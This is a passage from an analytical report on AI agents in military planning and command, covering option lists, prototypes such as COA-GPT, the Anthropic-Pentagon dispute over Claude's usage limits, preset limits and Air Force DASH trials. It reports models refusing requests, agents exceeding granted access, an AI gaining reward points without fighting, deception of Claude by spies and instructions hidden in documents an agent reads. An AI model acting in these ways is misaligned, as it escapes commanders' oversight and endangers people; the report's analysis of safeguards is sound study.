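The software ranks the remaining plans and presents the best few. Any ranking needs weights, such as how much extra chance of success would justify losing another tank. Whoever sets the weights influences the decision before the commander sees the list. Park and colleagues also want the system to explain its results, including the phase at which each plan gains or loses its advantage, so that the commander can judge whether the top plan is the best.

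Once the commander has picked a plan, someone has to turn it into orders for every unit involved. In the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024), Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, then military fellows at Harvard, argue that AI agents could draft these orders and save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle, though they don't cite a trial that measured the saving. The drafted orders also need their own check, because a commander's approval of a plan to block a bridge is no safeguard if the software then writes an order to destroy it.

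### Who vets the options, and when

A commander who hears that an option is "vetted" needs to know who or what vetted it. Software can check a plan in seconds and doesn't get tired, but it checks only what someone has programmed it to check. Some checks are also better than others. A no-strike list or a separate simulator can show that a plan is unacceptable, but a language model's explanation of why its own plan is feasible is not an independent check.

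Staff officers and lawyers can question a plan's assumptions. A lawyer may ask how old the photograph of a barracks is, or point out that children's clothes are drying on its balconies. This review can take from minutes to days. If software produces 30 plans a minute, the lawyers have to ignore most of them or skim them all.

A force can also vet responses in advance and store them in a playbook. In peacetime, its planners work out responses to situations they can foresee, and lawyers and engineers examine each one without time pressure. When one of those situations arises, the software finds the matching response and fills in the details, and the commander approves it. At the air base in the earlier example, a stored response might be to isolate infected office computers. The commander can approve quickly because most of the checking is already done, but the value of that checking depends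 on how closely the actual situation matches the one that was vetted. Legal approval to attack an empty warehouse, for example, does not cover attacking it when families are sheltering inside. If the AI is allowed to start the stored response by itself, the force has moved from option-list approval to preset limits.

Staff and lawyers can't examine a new plan within seconds, so an option that reaches a commander that fast has either passed only software checks or come from a playbook. The Department of War promises rigorous testing and oversight for Agent Network as a whole, but does not specify in its announcement who or what checks each option before the commander sees it.

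### One drone option and one cyber option

In the invented example from earlier, a commander wants to stop supply trucks from using a certain road tonight. The software proposes three options. Six drones could attack the convoy where the road crosses a culvert. Cyber operators could scramble the database the enemy uses to dispatch its trucks. Or a surveillance drone could follow the trucks to their depot without attacking. The table shows what vetting finds for the first two.

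| Check | Drones attack the convoy | Operators scramble the database |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | The culvert is 18 km away, and the drones can fly 25 km | Operators have had hidden access for five months, but must test whether yesterday's software update broke their tool |
| Law | Army trucks carrying ammunition are lawful targets, but civilian vehicles on the same road are not | The database serves the army, but it also schedules fuel for a hospital |
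| Expected civilian harm | A village bus crosses the culvert at 22:15 | The hospital has fuel for two days, so it can cope with one night's disruption but not a week's |
| Conflict with other operations | A friendly patrol reaches the road at 23:00 | An intelligence unit reads the convoy schedule from the same database every evening |
| Reversibility | None | The enemy can restore the database from a backup |

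The drones would trap the convoy by disabling its first and last trucks. If each drone has a 60 percent chance of disabling its truck, two drones per truck give an 84 percent chance of stopping each truck and a 71 percent chance of stopping both. Three per truck raise the chance of stopping both to about 88 percent, which is why the software's proposed plan uses six drones. But this calculation assumes that the drones fail independently. If the enemy has put a jammer near the culvert, all six may fail together, and a staff officer who knows about the jammer would put the chance well below 88 percent.

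A lawyer asks how the crew will know that the trucks belong to the army. She adds two conditions: an operator must look at the convoy on camera before the attack, and the drones must turn back if a civilian vehicle is within 100 metres. Because of the bus and the patrol, staff limit the attack to between 22:30 and 22:50. If the commander hasn't decided by then, the software should withdraw the option or repeat the checks, because otherwise the commander would be approving an attack based on a situation that no longer exists.

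The cyber option endangers fewer people but, unlike the drone option, it puts the intelligence unit's access to the convoy schedules at risk. When the database fails, enemy technicians will look for the cause, and they will probably find the way in and close it. They may also recognise the tool and remove it from other networks where it is still in use. American planners describe this choice as weighing the intelligence gain against the loss. If the enemy already has a 2 percent chance of discovering the access on any given night, the access would otherwise last another 50 nights on average, so the operation would give up about 50 evenings of schedules to stop the trucks for one night. It would also undermine future drone attacks, because the drone crews know when to expect a convoy only from those schedules.

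That trade may be worth making on the night before a major offensive. A program can help by listing everything that depends on the access, but only if the intelligence unit has shared that information, which a secretive unit may not want to do. The decision also may not be the commander's alone. The agency that obtained the access may object, and then someone senior to both has to decide.

The commander picks the third option and has the surveillance drone follow the trucks. An hour ago, she learned by telephone that the two sides will exchange prisoners on the same road in the morning. No database contained that fact, and attacking the convoy might have stopped the exchange.

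### What the prototypes can do

The US Army has been testing software of this kind for several years, and the US Air Force has also held trials of AI-generated options. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early version from the Army Research Laboratory, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date. The researchers gave the model a mission, a description of the terrain, extracts from military doctrine and a list of every unit's position. Within seconds, it produced a plan that gave each friendly unit one command. A human could then ask for changes in ordinary language, and finishing a plan this way took a few minutes.

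The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. A plan gained ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across. For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. The best version scored on average 3.4 percent below a human expert who directed the units in real time. The language model needed no simulated battles for training, whereas an older AI method had needed 112,000 for the same scenario.

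COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the human expert or the older methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because each unit received a single command at the start and followed it whatever happened. The enemy was easy to plan against, since most of its units waited in fixed defensive positions. The test provides little evidence about a commander's judgement, because the human feedback was the same two scripted instructions every time. COA-GPT ran its simulations only after a human had approved the plan, so a commander using this version would have had to choose without knowing how the plans performed.

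In July 2026, the Army took a later version of the software to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the software's aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, says a major difficulty comes at the start of the process, when intent must be conveyed clearly to machines and the soldiers involved are in different places. The new version lets leaders draw on a shared map as well as type. The laboratory published its account five days before the exercise ended and reported no results, so the trial does not yet show whether soldiers plan better with the software.

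A second Army project is for leaders of much smaller units, who have no staff. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the military academy at West Point that connects to the mapping software soldiers already carry. In the first of its two functions, a squad leader draws a route and watches a simulated squad follow it, which can help her estimate how long the move will take and at what range the shooting may start. This worked in an early test with one squad of about ten soldiers. The simulated soldiers can't take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery, so the results are rough.

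The second function is supposed to generate plans, and so far it has failed. Corbett put a simulated squad into a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at Fort Irwin, and had an AI learn by trial and error how to destroy an enemy squad. He allowed six hours, roughly the time such a unit has for planning, on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. All five training variants finished in under four hours, but none produced a squad that could win. Corbett now wants to have the AI improve on the leader's own plan instead of generating the first option itself. He has not yet tested this idea or studied whether the tool saves real leaders any time or effort.

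Agent Network is much more ambitious than either prototype. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the software executive Vishal Sikka argues that a language model performs only limited computation for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. A model can partly get around this limit by working in more steps or by passing calculations to another program, which is a good reason to keep the simulator separate from the model that writes the plans. Offices across the Pentagon are also building their own agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme expects that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. A commander's options may then depend on agents that nobody on her staff is monitoring.

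### What can be counted and what can't

Gallitelli mainly criticises COA-GPT for judging plans by what it can count. He compares its scores with the "body count" of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, wanted numerical measures of progress, and the number of enemy dead became one of them. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and it didn't measure the enemy's will to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

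COA-GPT can score a plan that destroys 12 enemy units above one that surrounds them and persuades them to surrender. The score leaves out civilian deaths, the loyalty of the population and the soldiers' morale. The simulation also assumes that every unit's location is known, although commanders in war often lack this information. Gallitelli fears that plans perfect for the simulation will fail in the real world, and that precise numbers will lead commanders to underestimate whatever the numbers leave out.

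AGAMOTTO's results are a small example. Destroying the whole enemy squad was worth about 9.5 points. The AI also earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought its soldiers closer to the enemy, or up to 10 points over a 5,000-step run if it made a decision at every step. Three of the five variants averaged about 8 points without killing any enemies, while the only variant whose squad killed anyone averaged 2. Corbett thinks the AI settled too early on behaviour that was better than the nearby alternatives but far from the best. The points for getting closer may explain why, because a squad could earn them without fighting.

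Defenders of option lists can answer part of this criticism. Gallitelli himself considers numbers indispensable for working out how large a force a task needs. Staffs usually have time to compare only two or three plans, while software can generate dozens, perhaps including an encirclement that a tired staff would have missed. Bad scores also do less damage when a commander can reject the top-scoring plan.

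A commander can choose only from the plans the software shows her. If it ranks 40 plans by enemy losses and displays the top three, all three will be plans for killing many enemies. A better list would include the best plan by each of several standards, such as the fastest, the least likely to harm civilians and the easiest to stop halfway.

Gallitelli proposes other improvements for a version he calls COA-GPT 2.0. It would show ranges and levels of confidence instead of single scores, revise plans as new information arrives and return control to a human when its uncertainty passes a set threshold. These changes would help with uncertain facts, such as the enemy's position, but less with factors that have no agreed measure, such as morale and leadership. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel who studied past battles, tried to include both in a formula for fighting power, and South African mathematicians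 later found errors in it. A commander who wants to know whether a village will turn against her troops may learn more from an officer who has talked to its elders than from the system.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, it accepted the company's restrictions on the use of its Claude models. Two of these, bans on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, later caused the dispute. Neither ban stops Claude from helping to prepare options for a commander. According to Park and colleagues, the US military has built Claude into the Maven Smart System, where it helps analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

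By then, the Pentagon had changed its terms. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) explains that a strategy memorandum of January 2026 ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days. The memorandum said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic refused to give up its two bans. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which allowed it to exclude Anthropic's products from defence work.

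The Pentagon argues that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces operate, and that a model with built-in restrictions might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon gave evidence in court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

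Besides its argument about reliability, two facts reported in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) support Anthropic. The company later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a company does, whatever its motives.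 Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Emil Michael has since described a wider disagreement. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If he is right, the dispute affects option lists as well as autonomous weapons. But his account is hard to reconcile with the two bans that Anthropic defended in public, or with Claude's reported role in Maven and the Iran campaign.

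Rosen thinks both sides are relying on contracts in place of public rules on military AI. A restriction that a company trains into its model also filters a commander's options, although nobody in her chain of command chose it. If a model that controls interceptors refuses to fire, the base may have only seconds to find another defence. But if a model that prepares options refuses to draft one, the staff can write it themselves, provided that the system records the refusal and shows it to them. Otherwise, the commander won't know that an option is missing.

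## The case for setting limits in advance and letting AI act inside them

Unreported refusals are only one way software can narrow a commander's choice before she sees it. Suppose the software in the supply road example has spent the afternoon moving all six armed drones to the culvert. At 22:30 it prompts the commander to approve or reject an attack. She can reject it, but she can't stop the convoy at a bridge ten kilometres further north instead, because no drone could now get there in time.

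Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, reject the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval. Their May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, *Synthesized Command & Control*, calls it "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person is asked to approve lethal force, they argue, algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets. A human could approve every intermediate step, but that would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. If an agent takes 300 small steps a minute and each approval takes two seconds, a minute of work needs ten minutes of approvals. Annett and Giordano conclude that people should make their decisions beforehand and build them into the software.

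CSIS shares the premise, and would treat the software that merges sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system. But a force could require approval at a few important steps, rather than once at the end or hundreds of times along the way. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved four to six steps in each campaign. A commander could likewise approve the positioning of her drones at four in the afternoon and the attack at half past ten. This would answer much of the objection, as long as someone can tell in advance which few steps matter.

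### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano propose a system called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Before an operation starts, the people designing and configuring the system would encode the commander's intent, the rules of engagement, policy restrictions and the acceptable level of risk. The software would then apply this guidance to every decision it makes, including where to send a drone and which target to rank first.

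The guidance would take the form of constraints and weights. A constraint removes an option altogether, while a weight only lowers its score. For example, a constraint might forbid the software to attack anything within 200 metres of a hospital. If a weight instead subtracts 50 points for each expected civilian injury, a target worth 200 points still has a positive score with three expected injuries. A commander therefore needs to know which of her instructions the engineers have turned into constraints and which into weights.

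Annett and Giordano also describe the proposal mathematically, treating an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, much as an engineer splits sound into low and high notes. Low frequencies represent things that rarely change, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A(f) is the agent's activity at frequency f, and W(f) is the weight that the commander's guidance gives to that frequency. Applying W(f) to A(f) produces S(f), the behaviour that occurs. If "applying" means multiplying, as in an audio equaliser, then S(f) = W(f) × A(f). A weight of 1 leaves a kind of behaviour unchanged, 0.2 cuts it to a fifth and 0 removes it. The system might turn down its fast reactions near a village but leave them at full strength over open sea.

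This is more an analogy than a design. Annett and Giordano give no method for measuring the frequency of a decision, and they report no trial. Frequency is also a poor guide to harm, since swerving round a tree and firing at a van are both fast reactions. Annett and Giordano are now working with fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be 70 percent true. That suits graded judgements, but launching a missile is a yes-or-no decision, so someone still has to choose the cut-off for launching.

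Their position on approval has also changed. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) required immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. They accepted the delay because they thought only human reasoning could weigh proportionality and collateral risk. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published a week before the Breaking Defense article, called for mandatory human checkpoints "at defined escalation thresholds". Both requirements are hard to reconcile with the claim that final approval comes too late, and the Breaking Defense article doesn't explain whether they still stand. A force could therefore adopt SYNTHComm either in addition to human approval or in place of it.

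### Subordinates who can't call headquarters

Armies have long set limits and let people act within them. Under mission command, which the Prussian army developed about 150 years ago, a commander states her intent and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. If they lose contact with headquarters, they keep acting on that intent. NATO has made mission command its overarching command philosophy.

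In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a cyber officer in the US Air Force, wants the Pentagon to set limits for AI agents in advance, as military orders already do with abort criteria and escalation thresholds. He points out that orders include these because commanders have never been able to count on a working radio. At home he runs dozens of agents that search for underpriced AI hardware, and he expects them to keep working when he can't be reached. He admits that his basement setup doesn't translate to combat.

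Hepworth, Assaad and two other Australian researchers (2026) make a more academic version of the argument in *Meaningful Human Command*. They object to "meaningful human control", the phrase many diplomats and campaigners use for the human role they want to preserve. They argue that direct control needs a link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows the machine to human speed. They would instead have a human command the machine, which would then act within the commander's intent. But they concede that mission command applies only partly to machines. Drawing on a 2020 American assessment, they say a machine can manage competence and the acceptance of risk. They give shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative a "yes and no", and mutual trust a "no", since a machine can't trust its commander in return. Initiative matters most here, and they warn that a machine is more likely to misinterpret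 its commander's intent and exceed its bounds in more complex settings.

A commander also learns what a lieutenant can do by watching him, and can assume that an officer who plans a battalion's fuel supply can read a map. With AI, success at a hard task doesn't show that the model can do an easier one. Nichols cites results from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander therefore has to base an agent's limits on tests of the particular tasks she will assign it. Agents that run on the same model also share its flaws, so a thousand of them may misread an order in the same way, whereas a lieutenant who misreads it misdirects only his own platoon.

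Nichols proposes a year-long trial in which half a dozen officers each command a unit of AI agents with ten human staff, including a lawyer who sets boundaries before each mission. He would begin with intelligence and cyber operations but "hold the line before kinetic force", meaning physical attack. A contributor to The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* would go further and let a commander authorise a system to find and destroy targets in a defined area during a battle with no civilians present. In other cases, the commander might authorise it only to watch the area.

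### What an agent may do and what it can do

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point in June 2026 that American policy requires commanders to be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but provides no mechanism to ensure this before a machine acts. At the air base, the officer's orders might let the agent isolate only office laptops, but if the agent has an administrator's password that also works on the radar computers, it can access those too. Nichols describes a real mismatch of this kind, in which three of Anthropic's own tests caused outside incidents after a configuration error gave models internet access they had been told they lacked.

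An AI agent's access is hard to limit by tool because the same tool can do both harmless and disastrous things. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that can reassign units. It might move a maintenance team from one support area to another. An hour before the main attack, it might use the same command to move the unit screening that attack. Both are reassignments, so a tester who samples one action from each category could try the first and never see the second.

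Oktenli proposes three remedies. The first is to check permission outside the AI model, at the point where its decision becomes an action. The deception that spies used on Claude in 2025 could not have worked on a separate program that compares each command with a list. The second is to make the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. The third is to give the agent less freedom as the stakes rise, so that it might reposition a sensor by itself but need a human's authorisation for a strike near protected civilian buildings.

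The outside check protects against an agent that disobeys or that someone has deceived, but it does little against one that misidentifies what it sees. If the recognition software labels an ambulance as an army truck, the checking program relies on that label and lets the attack proceed. Oktenli himself points out that checking single commands also misses harm that builds up over a sequence of permitted steps.

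### One night's limits at the air base

The duty officer at the invented base could write the following limits before her shift.

The system may launch interceptors at uncrewed aircraft within four kilometres of the runway, but not over the village to the east.

**Expiry.** The permission ends at 06:00, before the transport aircraft arrive. Richard and colleagues would also put an expiry date on test results, because an agent that stores memories can start to behave differently even if its software stays the same.

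A cap requires the system to get an officer's approval after 16 launches before it can launch more. If an enemy feeds it false radar tracks, the base loses only 16 interceptors. An enemy who knows the cap may send 16 cheap decoys first, so the system should alert the officer at the tenth launch. In cyber operations, the cap has to limit the number of machines affected. A cap on the number of commands is nearly useless, since one command can spread to thousands of machines.

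The drones fly at 30 metres a second and appear four kilometres out. If the base must launch before they come within 1.5 kilometres, it has 83 seconds. Identification takes 20 of those, leaving 63, which is enough for a 15-second veto window. But if the system announces 12 launches at once, the officer has little more than a second to consider each. She needs one button that cancels all of them, and time to look at the group as a whole.

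The system must hand the decision to a human if the radar and the cameras disagree, or if an aircraft is broadcasting a civilian identity code.

The system keeps a log of what its sensors showed, which limits were in force, what it did and what a human changed. It should also record the actions that the limits blocked, because many blocked actions suggest that the limits or the agent need attention.

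A veto window and Oktenli's pause may last equally long, but if the officer says nothing, the system acts at the end of a veto window and aborts at the end of the pause. If the officer misses one announcement in 20, that action goes ahead unreviewed under a veto window and never happens under the pause. Aborting is the safer default for a strike that the commander's own side has chosen to make, but it's a bad default for an interceptor, because then the incoming drone hits the base.

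The same disagreement arises when the link to headquarters fails. Nichols wants agents to keep acting on the commander's intent, and Oktenli wants high-stakes actions to stop unless they are authorised. Both can be right, but for different missions. An agent that collects intelligence can usually carry on safely, while a drone looking for trucks near a village should turn back. The commander has to specify in advance which the agent should do, because it can't return the decision to a human it can't reach.

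### Four actions compared

The table applies three criteria to four possible actions. Each entry gives the facts and then the arrangement that those facts favour, taken alone.

| Action | Time available | Reversibility | Possible harm | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic on one's own network | Unknown, perhaps seconds: direct execution | A technician can undo it in minutes: direct execution | Slight for office computers, grave for the radar feed: preset limits | Preset limits that exclude the radar feed |
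| Jamming an incoming drone | About two minutes at most: direct execution | The jammer can be switched off, but a crashed drone stays crashed: preset limits | Debris, and disruption to friendly or civilian radio: preset limits | Preset limits on area, frequency and duration |
| Striking a vehicle near homes | Usually minutes or hours: option list | None: option list | Deaths of residents or of wrongly identified passengers: option list | Option list |
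| Disabling an enemy power controller | Usually days, after months of preparation: option list | Uncertain, since a restart may suffice or equipment may burn out: option list | Loss of power to hospitals and water pumps, and retaliation: option list | Option list |

The time available determines whether a human can approve an action, while reversibility and potential harm determine how much that approval matters. The first two actions leave little time for approval and do little damage if the limits are sensible. In the last two, a mistake could kill people, and the attacker usually chooses the moment, so waiting for approval does little harm. None of the four calls for direct execution without limits, since even the block on one's own network needs an exception for the radar feed.

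The criteria conflict when an action is urgent, irreversible and dangerous. Suppose a truck full of explosives is 20 seconds from the gate, with houses on both sides of the road. Annett and Giordano recommend deeper human involvement where the risk is high and more autonomy, with safeguards, where time is short, so their advice supports both here. An option list would come too late, and Oktenli's pause would end in an abort, after which the truck would explode at the gate. With preset limits, the commander at least has to decide beforehand, when she has time to consult a lawyer and study a map of the houses. She may also find that a concrete barrier 300 metres up the road would make the shot unnecessary.

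### Cases that nobody foresaw

Writing limits in advance assumes that planners can anticipate what will happen. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, tests this assumption against medicine, where since the 1970s patients have written directives on the treatment they want if they can no longer decide. She proposes a similar "advance control directive", in which a commander would authorise a machine's future actions. Medical directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but Devitt cites extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations go deep enough to cover the many ways an illness can develop. She says militaries should take this evidence seriously.

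Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to the functions planners can foresee. She would also have commanders rehearse in simulators, which would slow a fast cyber defence enough for a person to work through each decision and speed up a weeks-long underwater patrol. Rehearsal can also expose duties that a list of prohibitions leaves out. For example, she asks whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat nearby if doing so would reveal the vessel's position.

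However, an enemy can exploit limits set in advance. If software may not attack within 100 metres of a civilian vehicle, an enemy who learns this will put one in every convoy. Richard and colleagues see the same problem with borrowing the approach of self-driving car makers, who declare the weather, road types and speeds for which they have tested a car. Nobody can describe a battlefield as fully, because the enemy will try to create conditions the description doesn't cover. Richard and colleagues still think a force can justify trusting an agent in one narrow role under stated conditions, though not across a whole headquarters. They base this conclusion on a review of 240 documented testing practices, most of which predate AI agents, and ran no tests of their own.

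Very detailed instructions also carry risks. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a rigid, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Tight limits make a machine predictable but unable to adapt when the plan fails. Giving it a broad statement of intent lets it adapt, but this works only if it interprets that intent correctly.

### Orders that a machine can misread

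The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants commanders to direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language that states effects, constraints, timing and priorities, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army, considers ordinary language badly suited to this. Words have several meanings, and speakers leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. In the order "Stop the trucks using that road tonight", "stop" could mean block or destroy, and "tonight" could end at midnight or at dawn. The order also omits the commander's preference not to lose any soldiers. Even people who speak the same language and serve in the same army misunderstand orders, as the British did in the charge of the Light Brigade.

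A misreading can also be hard to notice. Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that suddenly changes its priorities. An outside observer can't tell whether it responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander.

Armies reduce ambiguity by giving orders in fixed formats and having the receiver repeat them back. Software could do the same, turning "tonight" into 22:30 to 04:00 and "stop" into a named effect, then displaying the result for the commander to confirm. Freestone welcomes such measures, but he would still not let language-driven agents make autonomous decisions in high-stakes tasks. One of his reasons is that a language model receives orders and information through the same channel, so an enemy can hide an instruction in a document the agent reads.

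The most convincing reply is to separate limits from intent. A checking program can enforce a precise limit such as "No launches after 06:00", whatever the agent has read or misread. "Keep the runway open" is too imprecise to enforce this way, so it can only guide the agent's choices. With this division, an agent that misunderstands its orders can't send interceptors over the village, as long as the system knows where the interceptors are. But it can still waste them without breaking any limit, for example by firing all 16 to protect an empty hangar and leaving the runway undefended.

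## How much time approval costs

Planners and lawyers may need days to set good limits in advance, and a force has less reason to do that work if a commander can approve each action in time.

After a target is detected, a staff or a program generates options and presents them to the approver. The options wait until she is free to review them and decide, and her order then travels to whoever carries it out. Only the waiting and the reviewing are strictly due to approval, because a system that acts by itself also has to work out what to do and pass on the order.

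AI already shortens the other three parts while a human still approves. COA-GPT and Agent Network are attempts to speed up the first. For presentation, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one screen. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists tools in Maven for merging intelligence, tracking objects, and creating and comparing courses of action. Maven also speeds up sending orders. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that once a human approves, Maven passes the target data and fire orders to the artillery units, so nobody has to retype them.

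Software does less to shorten the time spent waiting and reviewing. It can save the approver some reading by highlighting what has changed since the last request, but it can also lengthen the wait by sending her requests faster than she can decide on them.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has timed some of this work in a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, software companies and a team of military programmers build tools over about two weeks, and battle managers use them in a simulated fight.

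In the first trial, in April 2025, four companies and the military team wrote software that recommends which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. Teams of American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the teams decided seven times faster on average with the software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the humans alone, with a similar error rate. Because the teams used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

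The second trial, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon for each target. Six companies and one military team took part, and the Air Force compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that humans took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, the software was 120 times faster per batch and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, the trials' director, said it was 16 times faster, a figure Collins repeats in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026). The officers may have measured different things. For example, only one of them may have included the time people spent using the software.

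Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer who spent five seconds on each of the roughly 300 solutions per problem would need about 25 minutes per problem, longer than the unaided crews took to write three plans. The software therefore has to discard nearly all its solutions before anyone sees them.

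The department says the software is as accurate as people, but Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. An approver could easily miss a mistake like that, and checking for it uses up some of the time the software saved.

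In the third trial, in September 2025, seven teams built tools that generate complete courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming and other support that an attack needs. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 percent of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were workable. Ohlund also described the software as "up to 90% faster", but going from 19 minutes to less than one cuts the time by about 95 percent.

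Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the humans unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Some participants were junior, including an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and work with unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and spreadsheets so its software could read them, and an enemy is unlikely to leave time for that. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that a force can carry out.

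In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger trial called MASH, which linked the tasks from the first three trials. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six. That would be roughly ten minutes each, though his team also had a week more practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" matched the earlier trials. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a faster kill chain at the next DASH, held in July 2026, but gives no figures for speed or workable plans.

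The Air Force designed these trials, selected the companies and published the results, and it wants to buy such software. Its figures are reasonable evidence that software can draft a plan in seconds when it has clean data and a well-defined task. They are weaker evidence that the software plans better than people. The 97 percent is the best score among several tools, which is partly luck, while the 48 percent is the typical human result. The official accounts leave out how many plans the judges scored and how much the results varied. An independent team could test whether the software plans better by having experienced staff and every tool plan the same operation, and having judges score the plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

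The trials also mostly measured plan generation. The first came closest to measuring approval, because its seven-fold improvement applied to decisions that humans and software made together, but the published average does not separate the time people spent reviewing from the time they spent on everything else.

### Artillery targeting and the 72-hour air cycle

The comparison of 20 soldiers using Maven with 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq War comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps had more time than the DASH teams to get its software working. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, its first experiment with Maven in August 2020 did not go especially well. By 2022, Maven was central to the corps' artillery and missile targeting.

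The comparison with 2003 measures staff rather than time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in an early exercise called Scarlet Dragon, a decision that might have taken as long as five hours took one hour with AI.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar software could speed up the planning of air strikes, which takes 72 hours. Headquarters spends the first 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into objectives. Choosing and ranking targets takes 24 hours. Matching them with weapons and aircraft takes 30 hours, the first 12 of which overlap with the previous stage. Staff then need six hours to write and send out the detailed order, which leaves 12 hours before the day's missions begin.

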